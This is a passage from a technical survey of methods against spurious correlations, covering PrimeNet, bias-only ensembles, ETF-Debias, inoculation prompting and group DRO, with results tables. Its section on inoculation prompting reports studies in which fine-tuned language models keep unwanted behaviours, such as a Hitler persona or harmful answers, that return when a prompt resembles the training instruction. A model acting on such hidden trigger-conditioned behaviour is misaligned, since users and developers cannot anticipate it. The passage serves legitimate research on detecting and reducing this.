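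With a fixed set of demonstrations, success generally held steady or kept rising even after the validation error had begun to grow. On two tasks, policies trained on more demonstrations of the same kind did slightly worse than those trained on fewer, and networks four times as large did not remove the effect. A developer choosing between two scalings or two priming variables therefore can't rely on the validation error and needs to run the policies.

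## How well priming worked in tests

Wen and colleagues tested PrimeNet on animal photographs, simulated driving and simulated robots. It scored higher than ordinary training on all three, but priming itself does not explain every gain. Comparing PrimeNet with two simpler methods helps show how much priming contributes. One gives a model only the key input, and the other averages the outputs for the full input and the key input.

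### Animal photographs

Wen and colleagues used a difficult split of the NICO photograph collection. The split came from *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021), which introduced a rival method called CaaM. It has ten animals, each in ten labelled contexts such as "on grass" or "at home", but only seven of an animal's contexts occur in training. The training set keeps all the photographs from the first of these seven contexts and only 2% of those from the last. As far as possible, each animal has a different most common context, for example grass for dogs and snow for cats, so the context works as a spurious cue.

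The out-of-distribution test covers all ten contexts, with the same number of examples from each of the seven familiar ones and twice as many from each new one. Dogs on snow appear only in this test, and they are conflicting examples because snow mostly appeared with cats in training.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.11% | 42.61% |
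| Crop alone | 62.78% | 47.54% |
| Averaging | 63.33% | 47.69% |
| CaaM | 70.00% | 46.62% |
| PrimeNet | 71.11% | 49.00% |

On the out-of-distribution test, PrimeNet gained 6.4 percentage points over ordinary training. The crop alone gained 4.9 points, about three quarters of that, and beat all six other methods, which scored between 41.46% and 45.23%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from information about the animal's location, which the other six methods did not receive.

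It is unclear whether PrimeNet does better than the crop alone. Wen and colleagues give one score per method and don't report how much scores varied between training runs. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* describes a test set that would contain 6,500 photographs, but the out-of-distribution scores that Wen and colleagues measured themselves all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,300. If 1,300 is the true size, PrimeNet classified 19 more photographs correctly than the crop alone and 17 more than averaging. A score near 50% on that many photographs has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could easily produce leads this small. Chance is unlikely to explain PrimeNet's lead over ordinary training, which is about 83 photographs.

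Wen and colleagues took the out-of-distribution scores for ordinary training, CaaM and most other rivals from *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* instead of rerunning the methods. The comparison still seems reasonable, because PrimeNet used the same learning rates and number of epochs, and it scored 43.92%, close to the borrowed 42.61%, when Wen and colleagues gave both of its modules the whole photograph.

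PrimeNet's in-distribution accuracy also rose, so the gap between the two tests hardly changed, from 23.5 points with ordinary training to 22.1 with PrimeNet. Wen and colleagues suggest that the training set covers even its own contexts so poorly that avoiding shortcuts helps on the in-distribution test too. But the in-distribution scores all fit a test of 180 photographs, so PrimeNet's five-point gain may be only nine more photographs classified correctly.

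The benchmark also measures more than reliance on backgrounds, because some of its "contexts" describe the animal itself. For instance, white bears and spotted cows appear only in the test, and cropping a photograph doesn't help with an unfamiliar coat.

### Driving in traffic

Wen and colleagues tested driving on Codevilla's NoCrash benchmark in the CARLA simulator. It has 25 routes in four kinds of weather, for a total of 100 drives at each of three levels of traffic. A policy completes a drive if the car reaches its destination in time without a collision. A timeout usually means the car failed to start, took a wrong turn or got stuck in traffic, and many timeouts are a typical sign of the copycat shortcut. No policy received the car's speed as input.

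The table gives results in the densest traffic, as means and standard deviations over three training runs.

| Method | Completed | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.1 ± 7.5 | 30.2 ± 7.9 | 36.1 ± 14.5 |
| Latest frame alone | 13.1 ± 1.8 | 76.4 ± 3.5 | 11.1 ± 2.9 |
| Averaging | 41.7 ± 3.1 | 43.7 ± 4.0 | 15.0 ± 0.8 |
| Adversarial method | 31.2 ± 5.2 | 34.4 ± 8.1 | 35.3 ± 9.6 |
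| Reweighting | 41.9 ± 6.2 | 33.9 ± 6.6 | 24.8 ± 7.9 |
| History dropout | 35.6 ± 3.5 | 45.3 ± 3.5 | 20.3 ± 5.6 |
| DAgger | 42.7 ± 5.7 | 35.0 ± 3.6 | 23.0 ± 7.1 |
| PrimeNet | 49.3 ± 3.6 | 39.4 ± 5.0 | 12.0 ± 1.9 |

Training on the key input alone works much worse here than ordinary training. A policy that gets only the latest frame can't estimate its own speed, so it tends to keep accelerating on straight roads until it crashes. PrimeNet had almost as few timeouts as this policy and about half as many collisions, so it seems to have used the earlier frames without copying from them as much as an ordinarily trained policy does.

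Compared with ordinary training, PrimeNet had 24 fewer timeouts, 15 more completed drives and 9 more collisions. The extra collisions don't necessarily mean that it drives less carefully, because a car that never starts moving is unlikely to hit anything. Among drives that did not time out, the collision rate was 47% with ordinary training and 44% with PrimeNet. Even so, a developer who thinks a crash is much worse than a stalled car might prefer reweighting, which had fewer collisions but twice as many timeouts.

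In lighter traffic, timeouts fell without a clear rise in collisions:

| Traffic | Method | Completed | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 78.4 | 1.6 | 20.0 |
| None | PrimeNet | 89.8 | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| Regular | Ordinary training | 67.1 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| Regular | PrimeNet | 81.1 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

On empty roads, reweighting did about as well as PrimeNet, with 0.6 collisions and 9.3 timeouts.

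Each method was run only three times, so the results are quite uncertain. In dense traffic, PrimeNet's lead over ordinary training is about three times its standard error, but its lead over reweighting is less than twice its standard error. PrimeNet probably helps in this simulator, but how it ranks against other remedies is less certain.

PrimeNet also beat DAgger, which Wen and colleagues call an "upper bound" because it can consult the expert during training. But DAgger was limited to 150,000 expert labels here and might have scored higher with more, so the result does not show that PrimeNet surpasses the best that expert help can achieve.

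*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested another remedy on the same benchmark. Its policy receives the current frame and a summary of the history, which a separate module learns by predicting how the expert's action changes. The policy completed 52.0 ± 2.3 drives in dense traffic and 78.1 ± 0.9 in regular traffic, so neither this method nor PrimeNet is clearly better. Two of the researchers also worked on PrimeNet, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods.

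PrimeNet's scores almost certainly come from the town and weather used in training. Wen and colleagues report the same scores for ordinary training as Chuang and colleagues, who specify that theirs come from those conditions. In new weather with dense traffic, Chuang and colleagues' policy completed 19.0 drives, while a policy trained the ordinary way completed 6.0. Wen and colleagues report no such test for PrimeNet.

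### Simulated robots

On the MuJoCo robots, Wen and colleagues trained each method three times and report the following rewards:

| Method | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 628 ± 99 | 2922 ± 1266 | 639 ± 121 |
| Latest state alone | 589 ± 94 | 4198 ± 433 | 489 ± 77 |
| Averaging | 504 ± 47 | 4659 ± 396 | 729 ± 50 |
| Adversarial method | 831 ± 108 | 3727 ± 926 | 1148 ± 81 |
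| Reweighting | 696 ± 28 | 2930 ± 1321 | 1062 ± 127 |
| History dropout | 539 ± 33 | 4069 ± 517 | 1215 ± 70 |
| DAgger | 2383 ± 294 | 4097 ± 418 | 1842 ± 10 |
| PrimeNet | 1124 ± 135 | 4798 ± 304 | 1448 ± 74 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, PrimeNet earned roughly twice the reward of ordinary training and clearly more than either simple way of using the key input. These results are good evidence for priming, though both robots did much better with DAgger.

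The Ant results are less convincing. The latest state alone did better than ordinary training, and averaging came within 139 points of PrimeNet, a gap smaller than the spread between runs. PrimeNet, averaging and the latest state alone all beat DAgger, but DAgger had only 8,000 expert labels on these tasks, so this comparison is again weak evidence about an upper bound.

### Which parts of PrimeNet matter

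Wen and colleagues also retrained PrimeNet, changing one part at a time. The table gives the results in dense traffic and, where they ran the same test, on NICO.

| Version | Completed | Collisions | Timeouts | NICO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeNet | 49.3 | 39.4 | 12.0 | 49.00% |
| Full input to both modules | 37.1 | 34.1 | 28.9 | 43.92% |
| Key input to both modules | 13.8 | 74.9 | 11.9 | 47.92% |
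| Full input to priming module, key input to main module | 31.7 | 28.3 | 40.0 | – |
| Early hidden layer as ζ | 39.8 | 32.6 | 28.1 | 45.00% |
| Late hidden layer as ζ | 44.8 | 40.0 | 15.9 | 48.62% |
| ζ joined to the input images | 51.4 | 37.4 | 12.7 | – |
| ζ joined to the image network's output | 49.6 | 37.3 | 13.3 | – |
| No stop-gradient | 44.4 | 39.2 | 17.1 | – |
| Priming module trained first | 47.3 | 43.4 | 9.8 | – |

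When both modules receive the full input, PrimeNet has the same structure but no longer uses the developer's knowledge of what matters in that input. This version completed only three more drives than an ordinarily trained network, so a second module and a preliminary estimate contribute little without the key input.

Swapping the two inputs hurt performance even more. The network still received every frame, but the history entered through the priming module, ζ. Timeouts rose to 40.0, slightly more than with ordinary training, presumably because the priming module learned to copy and passed its answer on. This is the closest Wen and colleagues came to testing a bad key input, and it supports their warning that a poorly defined one can make performance worse. They suggest that future work might discover key inputs automatically from data.

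When both modules received only the key input, the driving policy's completed drives fell sharply to 13.8, but accuracy on NICO fell by only about one point. Only the driving result clearly shows that PrimeNet combines the key input with useful information from the rest of the input.

The smaller changes are harder to interpret. For example, removing the stop-gradient lowered completed drives by 4.9 points, but the results without it varied by 5.5 points between runs.

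### Replacing the history with copies of one frame

Fewer timeouts suggest less copying, but a policy could also avoid timeouts by accelerating more often in general, so Wen and colleagues tested more directly whether policies rely on the previous action. They selected moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to accelerate. They then replaced all past frames with copies of the current one, which made the car appear to have been standing still, and counted how often the policy switched to stopping.

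The ordinary policy changed to a stop in 66.43% of cases, and PrimeNet did so in 27.89%. In one example with a clear road, the ordinary policy's acceleration fell from 0.75 to 0.05, while PrimeNet's rose from 0.70 to 0.75. The current frame had not changed, so a policy that responded mainly to the road should have continued to accelerate.

This is the most direct evidence that priming reduces copying, but it has limits. The priming module never sees past frames, so the test leaves ζ unchanged, which gives PrimeNet a built-in advantage. Priming is supposed to work this way, but it means the test doesn't show whether the main module has stopped relying on the history or only gives ζ enough weight to override it. PrimeNet also still switched to a stop in more than a quarter of cases. The test covers only one kind of copying and does not measure how often a moving car keeps going when it should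 brake, which matters more for collisions.

The percentages can only be compared within a single experiment. Chuang and colleagues used the same measure and found 40.88% for ordinary training, 22.96% for reweighting and 16.18% for their own policy. The last figure is lower than PrimeNet's, but the two methods cut their own baselines by similar proportions, about 60% for the policy and 58% for PrimeNet.

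Wen and colleagues also held the images fixed, set the acceleration in ζ first to 0 and then to 0.75, and measured how much the final action changed. The effect was large when the car was starting and smaller once it was moving. This fits the intended design, in which ζ gets the car moving and the history then helps to refine its actions. However, they illustrate the result with selected scenes and give no average effect.

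Activation maps show which parts of an image produce the strongest responses inside a network. In maps of two scenes, one with a red light and one with a pedestrian, PrimeNet responded strongly to these objects, while the ordinary policy responded little to the light and less than PrimeNet to the pedestrian. Two scenes can't establish a general pattern, and a strong response to part of an image doesn't prove that the network's decision depends on it.

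### Tests by other researchers

Independent tests of PrimeNet are rare, and the main one is much less favourable. In 2023, another group used four simulated robots and a lane-driving task in CARLA to compare several remedies for copying. They trained each method five times. The table gives normalised scores with standard errors, and higher scores are better.

| Task | States or frames seen | Ordinary training | PrimeNet |
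|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 32.5 ± 2.9 | 30.0 ± 1.6 |
| Hopper | 4 | 47.7 ± 3.4 | 45.3 ± 2.8 |
| Walker2D | 2 | 53.0 ± 2.7 | 48.5 ± 3.3 |
| Walker2D | 4 | 63.2 ± 6.3 | 79.2 ± 3.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 74.1 ± 2.3 | 61.5 ± 1.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 68.4 ± 2.6 | 45.5 ± 1.7 |
| Ant | 2 | 56.3 ± 3.5 | 51.7 ± 2.4 |
| Ant | 4 | 64.4 ± 1.8 | 58.2 ± 1.9 |
| CARLA lane driving | 3 | 52.5 ± 6.2 | 58.2 ± 2.2 |

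PrimeNet scored lower than ordinary training in seven of the nine settings. Several of the differences were small compared with their errors, but the drops on HalfCheetah were not. The only clear gain was on Walker2D with four states. The group's own method, which penalises information about the previous action in the policy's internal features, scored higher than PrimeNet in all nine settings.

This replication was inexact. Wen and colleagues had added noise to the joint velocities, while the later group removed velocities from most of the robots' inputs. A single state then contains the joints' positions but not their velocities, which makes it a poorer key input. On HalfCheetah, the policies received neither the angle nor the velocity of four of the robot's six joints, because the simulator's documentation didn't match its files. A weak ζ could therefore explain the worst results. Testing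 the latest state alone would have helped to check this, but the group did not do so.

The comparison may also have favoured the group's own method. They tried several strengths of its penalty on each task and reported the best, whereas PrimeNet has no such setting to tune. Ordinary training wasn't tuned this way either, so tuning can't explain why PrimeNet lost to it. A weak reimplementation of PrimeNet might explain that result. Chuang and colleagues' method beat ordinary training in all their own driving tests but lost to it in all nine settings here. The group's public code includes ordinary training and Chuang and colleagues' method but not PrimeNet, so other researchers can't easily check the group's version of PrimeNet.

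The later results make it unsafe to assume that the latest observation is a good enough key input for every robot. They don't refute the driving experiment, which used a different task, far more data and a network trained on the images themselves. The lane-driving policies learned from only 1,000 examples and used a fixed image network. No independent group appears to have repeated the NICO experiment or the drives in dense traffic. In 2026, Guo and colleagues still described causal confusion and related problems as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

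## Supplying the shortcut during training and removing it afterwards

PrimeNet gives a network a good rough answer and keeps supplying it after training. In other methods, the developer supplies the spurious cue during training in a form that is very easy to use, so the network gains little by learning to extract it from the input. After training, the developer removes the supplied cue and uses what the network learned from the rest of the input.

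### How a supplied cue changes the gradient

Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of two terms:

score = f(x) + b

The network computes f(x) from the full input, while b is a fixed number that depends only on the cue. With the logistic loss, each example changes f with a strength of

1/(1 + exp(label × (f(x) + b)))

The strength is small in an aligned example because b already points to the right label, and large in a conflicting example because b points to the wrong one.

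In the earlier logistic example, the core feature is always right and a cue of size 3 is right 95% of the time. A model that sees only the cue should be 95% confident in it, so b = ±log(0.95/0.05) = ±2.94. Before f has learned anything, each aligned example has a strength of 0.05 and each conflicting one 0.95. Aligned examples are 19 times as common, so the two groups contribute equally to the update. Their contributions add up for the core weight but cancel for the cue weight. One step of size 1 therefore gives a core weight of 0.095 and a cue weight of zero, compared with 0.5 and 1.35 in ordinary training.

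If the developer now removes b, f gets every example right. After ten steps, f alone scores 0.32 on an aligned example with label +1 and 1.38 on a conflicting example with the same label. After ten steps of ordinary training, the conflicting example still scored −1.17.

If b is too small, such as ±1, f still learns the cue, and after one step it scores −1.68 on the conflicting example. If b is too large, such as ±5, the conflicting examples dominate and f learns to go against the cue, scoring −0.33 on the aligned example.

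The method also needs some conflicting examples. Without them, supplying the cue only slows learning, and the cue weight stays three times the core weight.

### Ensembles with a bias-only model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used this idea before Wen and colleagues introduced priming. They first train a simple "bias-only" model on the cue. They then freeze it and train the main model as part of an ensemble with it. If p is the main model's list of probabilities for the possible answers and q is the bias-only model's, the ensemble answers with

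softmax(log p + log q)

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two labels, this is the two-term score above. After training, the main model answers alone.

Adding the logarithms is justified if the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues built a dataset that breaks this assumption by including a signal of when the cue was unreliable. When the signal showed that the cue was random, the main model learned to subtract the bias-only model's answer in advance. It gave an average probability of 22.5% to the class the cue indicated, when a third would have been right. They fixed this by letting the main model multiply log q by a weight that it computes for each example. The model sometimes set this weight near zero and learned the shortcut itself, so they added a penalty that pushes it to use the bias-only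 model.

Their largest gain was in visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. Models often guess from the question alone. The VQA-CP v2 benchmark exposes this by changing which answers are common between training and test. For example, most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", but the most common answer in the test is "skiing". The bias-only model saw only the question type. Ordinary training scored 39.18%, the plain sum of logarithms 39.93%, the version with a learned weight 48.69%, and the version with the penalty 52.05%. The last figure is probably too high, because they chose the strength of the penalty using the test data.

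Removing a shortcut can lower in-distribution accuracy. On a reading test with misleading sentences added to the passages, the best version raised the score from 42.54 to 51.84, but the score on unaltered passages fell from 80.61 to 75.94. Part of this drop may occur because the main model learns little from examples that the bias-only model already answers correctly.

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) trains the two parts together instead. A branch that sees only the question produces a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and the training procedure multiplies the main model's scores by these numbers before computing the loss. In the paper's example, the question is "What color is the banana?" and most bananas in the training data are yellow. The branch lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06 for a picture of a yellow banana and raises it from 0.69 to 1.20 for a green one. The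 developer removes the branch after training.

On VQA-CP v2, RUBi raised overall accuracy from 38.46% to 47.11%, averaged over five runs. Accuracy rose from 42.85% to 68.65% on yes-or-no questions and from 12.81% to 20.28% on counting questions, but stayed at about 43% on all other questions. The overall gain therefore doesn't show that the model learned to use the picture more for every kind of question.

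### ETF-Debias

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, cite Wen and colleagues as their inspiration but supply the bad cue instead of a good one. Their method, ETF-Debias, needs no bias-only model. It represents each value of the cue, such as each background, by a fixed vector (a list of numbers).

The vectors form a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF), which means they have equal length and point as far apart as possible. Two vectors point in opposite directions, and three are 120° apart. For K vectors, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1). Wang and colleagues chose this arrangement because of neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training on balanced data. The features of examples in the same class gather around one point, and the points for different classes spread out into an ETF. If a network learned the shortcut perfectly, its features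 should form the same arrangement, so the fixed vectors stand in for a fully learned shortcut.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Before training, create one vector m_b for each value b of the cue. The vectors have a random orientation and never change.
2. During training, compute features z from the image, look up the vector for that image's cue, and give both to the final layer. The score for class k is z · w_k + m_b · a_k, where w_k and a_k are learned weights.
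3. In use, replace m_b with zeros, so that only z · w_k remains.

The second term corresponds to b in the logistic example. Wang and colleagues observed that a_k quickly lines up with the vector of the cue that usually accompanies class k. The aligned examples then have a high probability of the right class, so they contribute little to the gradient, and the conflicting ones contribute more. Their derivation also splits this probability into a sum of two parts. The argument about the gradient doesn't need this step, which isn't valid when both terms are large. For example, exp(2 + 2) is about 55, but exp(2) + exp(2) is about 15.

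Nothing so far forces the network to use the vectors, and it might ignore them and learn the cue from the image. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second loss. They compute the output with the vector and again with zeros, subtract the second from the first, and train the difference to identify the cue. The subtraction isolates what the vector contributes. The full loss is

L = L_class + α L_cue

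where L_class is the usual cross-entropy and α sets the strength of the extra loss. The method still worked well without the extra loss, but a suitable α improved accuracy further.

The table gives accuracy on test sets without the spurious correlation, averaged over three runs. "Best rival" is the highest score among six other methods.

| Dataset | Spurious cue | Conflicting examples in training | Ordinary training | Best rival | ETF-Debias |
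|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (digits) | colour | 0.5% | 32.22% | 70.53% | 71.63% |
| Colored MNIST | colour | 1% | 48.45% | 83.34% | 81.97% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (objects) | type of image distortion | 0.5% | 17.06% | 36.66% | 40.06% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | type of image distortion | 5% | 39.46% | 62.43% | 65.34% |
| Biased FFHQ (faces) | gender | 0.5% | 53.27% | 67.07% | 73.60% |
| Biased FFHQ | gender | 5% | 78.87% | 87.40% | 94.00% |
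| Dogs & Cats | animal's colour | 1% | 51.96% | 78.87% | 80.07% |
| BAR (human actions) | background | 1% | 68.00% | 71.70% | 72.79% |

ETF-Debias scored highest in 15 of the 16 settings tested. The exception was Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting examples, where a method called Selecmix scored higher. Some of ETF-Debias's leads were tiny, such as 0.09 points on Colored MNIST with 5% conflicting examples, but its lead on face images was much larger than the variation between runs.

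ETF-Debias needs a label giving the value of the cue for every training image. This gave it an advantage over Selecmix and two other methods in the comparison, which did not use these labels. The other three methods did use them, and ETF-Debias beat all three in every setting, so the labels alone don't explain its results.

Accuracy dropped sharply when Wang and colleagues replaced the ETF with random vectors. This is surprising, because random vectors with many entries are already nearly at right angles to one another. The vectors' lengths may partly explain the drop, since the logistic example shows that the size of a supplied cue can change the outcome.

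### Inoculation prompting

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, and that dataset may teach a bad habit along with a useful skill. In inoculation prompting, each training prompt includes an instruction to show the bad habit, and developers leave this instruction out when the model is in use. Two groups published the technique in October 2025.

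In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

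In another experiment that supports this, they first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as one that mentioned Spanish directly. The effect was weaker in a similar test with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique on a spurious correlation. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance were always rated 3 or 4, and all others were rated 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed the correlation. One training instruction was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

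On average over at least ten runs, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Instructions that named the wrong cue, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, so adding an arbitrary instruction was not enough. The technique also worked when food was the cue and the reviews had no tags listing their topics.

Every training review followed the correlation, and in that case supplying the cue can't help the logistic model. The language model had an advantage because it could recognise sentiment before fine-tuning and still had to tell a 3 from a 4 among the reviews that mentioned ambiance.

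Wichers and colleagues also offer a simple formula for how well an instruction should work. Let T₀ be how strongly the original model shows a trait without the instruction, Tₛ how strongly it shows the trait with the instruction, and T* how strongly the training data shows it. After fine-tuning with the instruction, the level of the trait without the instruction should be

T₀ + k(T* − Tₛ)

where k measures how much of the training effect carries over when the instruction is absent. Suppose the model starts at 10, the data is at 90, and k is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the trait to 90. An instruction that already brings the model to 80 leaves a gap of only 10, so the trait rises to 20.

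This suggests trying several instructions on the original model and choosing the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. The correlation between how much unwanted behaviour an instruction produced and accuracy after fine-tuning was 0.90 in the restaurant experiment and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three others. The formula also predicts that an instruction will block a useful trait if it elicits that trait too. In one test, an instruction to be playful stopped the model from learning playfulness, but also from learning the empathy that the researchers wanted to keep.

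### Later tests and known failures

An instruction can only supply behaviour that the model is able and willing to produce. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that inoculation prompting did not stop a model from learning a cipher that it could not write when asked. They instead propose training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to produce the unwanted behaviour. They freeze this adapter, keep it attached while they train a second one on the main task, and then discard the first. This is close to the method of Clark and colleagues, with the frozen adapter in place of the bias-only model.

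The adapters prevented the model from reliably learning the cipher. Across nine experiments, the basic version suppressed unwanted behaviour strongly but kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. The results were too uncertain to establish how much the adapters improved on the best alternatives.

More seriously, the model may still learn the unwanted behaviour and show it only when something in the prompt resembles the training instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. They also trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the behaviour almost disappeared when the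 instruction was absent but returned in nearly 100% of answers when it was present. The behaviour also returned at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

Training a model on its own answers can reduce this problem. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 responded harmfully to unrelated questions under the exact training instruction 11.6% of the time when it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. After GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, similar instructions no longer caused any harmful responses. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar leak with an invented word in place of an ordinary instruction.

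Such leaks may matter little for a classifier whose prompt the developer writes. They matter more for a chatbot, because its users can accidentally write something close to the training instruction.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduced the leaks by putting the inoculation instruction on every example except a small set of clean ones, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. They assumed that the developer can find such a set. Clean examples play the same role as conflicting examples. They made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of the training run, giving them a variety of ordinary prompts instead of the instruction.

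In all six experiments, this reduced unwanted behaviour under prompts that did not ask for it. On average, it also preserved more of the wanted behaviour than plain inoculation did. Repeating the same examples with the inoculation instruction on all of them helped less, so repetition alone does not explain the gain. Leaks increased substantially when the clean set mistakenly included examples of the unwanted behaviour, but hardly changed when clean examples mistakenly received the inoculation instruction. The model still showed the unwanted behaviour when a prompt explicitly asked for it.

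These later studies are about habits such as flattery, writing in capitals and giving dangerous advice. They are good evidence of how inoculation can leak, but the evidence that it prevents a classifier from relying on a spurious cue comes mainly from the work on restaurant reviews.

### Choosing which cue to supply

The two directions of priming require different knowledge and fail in different ways. The table compares PrimeNet with ETF-Debias.

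| | Supplying a good cue (PrimeNet) | Supplying the bad cue (ETF-Debias) |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must know | Which part of the input matters most | Which cue is misleading |
| Needed for each training example | The key input, which a rule can extract | A label for the cue |
| Needed in use | The key input and both modules | Nothing extra |
| Shortcuts it acts against | Any that the key input does not contain | Only the one supplied |
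| Main danger | The key input contains the shortcut | Too few conflicting examples, or a second shortcut |

Developers who know where the answer lies should supply the good cue. If they instead know the shortcut and can label it, they should supply the shortcut. Inoculation prompting can use an accurate description of the shortcut instead of labels. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to find the unwanted factor without naming it first, which would help developers who know neither the shortcut nor where the answer lies.

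The pneumonia model is a good candidate for this method. A crop of the heart and lungs may be a poor key input, but hospitals usually record where each scan was taken. The developer could give the model the hospital's identity during training and blank it out afterwards, provided the data includes enough healthy patients from hospitals where pneumonia is common and enough sick patients from hospitals where it is rare.

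Supplying the good cue, the latest frame, suits driving better than supplying the shortcut, the previous action, even though the previous action is easy to label. The car's action is a number, so a developer could add the previous action to the network's output during training, but the network would then learn only the change from one action to the next. With the previous action removed, the network would output zero in a bend where the car should hold its steering angle, and the car would steer straight ahead. The latest frame avoids this problem because the policy can keep using it on the road.

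## Choosing among other remedies

Priming requires a rule that extracts the key input, and some developers can't write one. They may instead know which group each example belongs to, which hospital or region supplied it, or which few examples break the usual correlation.

Training data alone can't show which feature is the shortcut, as in the stars and moons example. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, cites a general result that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature is stable. A method that uses no extra knowledge therefore depends on an assumption about how shortcuts behave.

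### Group labels for every training example

A developer who knows the label and the cue of every example can use balanced sampling, which removes the correlation between them from the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, describe three ways to balance classes, which work for groups too:

- Subsetting discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one.
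- Upsampling keeps all the examples but draws from each group equally often.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on examples from small groups.

Waterbirds has only 56 training pictures of water birds on land, so subsetting would keep just 224 of its 4,795 pictures. Upsampling would show each of the 56 about 62 times as often as a picture of a land bird on land, which would make them easy for the network to memorise.

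Balancing only the classes requires no group labels, but it may change little. On Waterbirds, it raises water birds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% of the training examples, and 95% of the water birds are still on water.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} l(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. Each training step has three parts:

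1. Compute the average loss of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted sum of the group losses.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights under group DRO, their losses stay at 0.1 and 2.1, and η is 0.01. After 100 steps, the group with the higher loss has about 7.4 times the weight of the other. Unlike balanced sampling, which weights groups by size, group DRO weights them by how difficult they are for the model.

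Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO fails in a large network without further measures. Once the network has memorised every training example, the loss is near zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to improve. With early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on large weights, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task. Nguyen (2022) also warns that group DRO can overfit small groups, in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*.

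The developer also has to list the right groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved that, for at least one group, leaving it out means that either ordinary training already satisfies the group DRO objective or some solution to that objective does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. They did not prove that every omitted group does worse.

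Even a complete list of groups can be too coarse. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds changed between training and test, and most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy.

### Data from several environments

Sometimes a developer can't name the cue but knows that the data comes from several environments, such as hospitals or regions. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant to find features that predict the label in the same way in every environment.

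Suppose grass agrees with the label "cow" in 95% of pictures from one region and 80% from another, while a rough measure of shape agrees in 90% from both. If each feature is +1 or −1, the best logistic weight for grass alone is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in the first region and log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 in the second, so no single weight is best in both. The best weight for shape alone is log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 in both regions.

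IRM turns this into a penalty on the training loss. For each environment, the training program computes how fast that environment's loss would change if it scaled all the network's scores slightly up or down, and it adds the square of that rate to the training loss. If the scores already suit every environment, rescaling them can't lower the loss in any of them, so the penalty is zero.

The method works only if the cue's reliability varies between environments while the core feature's stays the same. If 95% of cows stand on grass in every region, the penalty does not discourage the network from relying on grass. Memorisation is a problem here too, because a network that fits every training example with near-zero loss also has a near-zero penalty.

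Gourabathina and colleagues tested IRM on chest X-rays, with the patients' race as the only known attribute, and measured accuracy on every combination of race and gender. Worst-group accuracy was 41.7% with ordinary training, 71.4% with IRM and 69.6% with group DRO. Retraining the last layer on balanced classes reached 71.1% without group labels for the training set. These scores varied by about 7 points between runs, so IRM had no clear advantage over this simpler method.

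### A small balanced set

A developer who can label the groups of only a small set of examples can use deep feature reweighting, a form of last-layer retraining:

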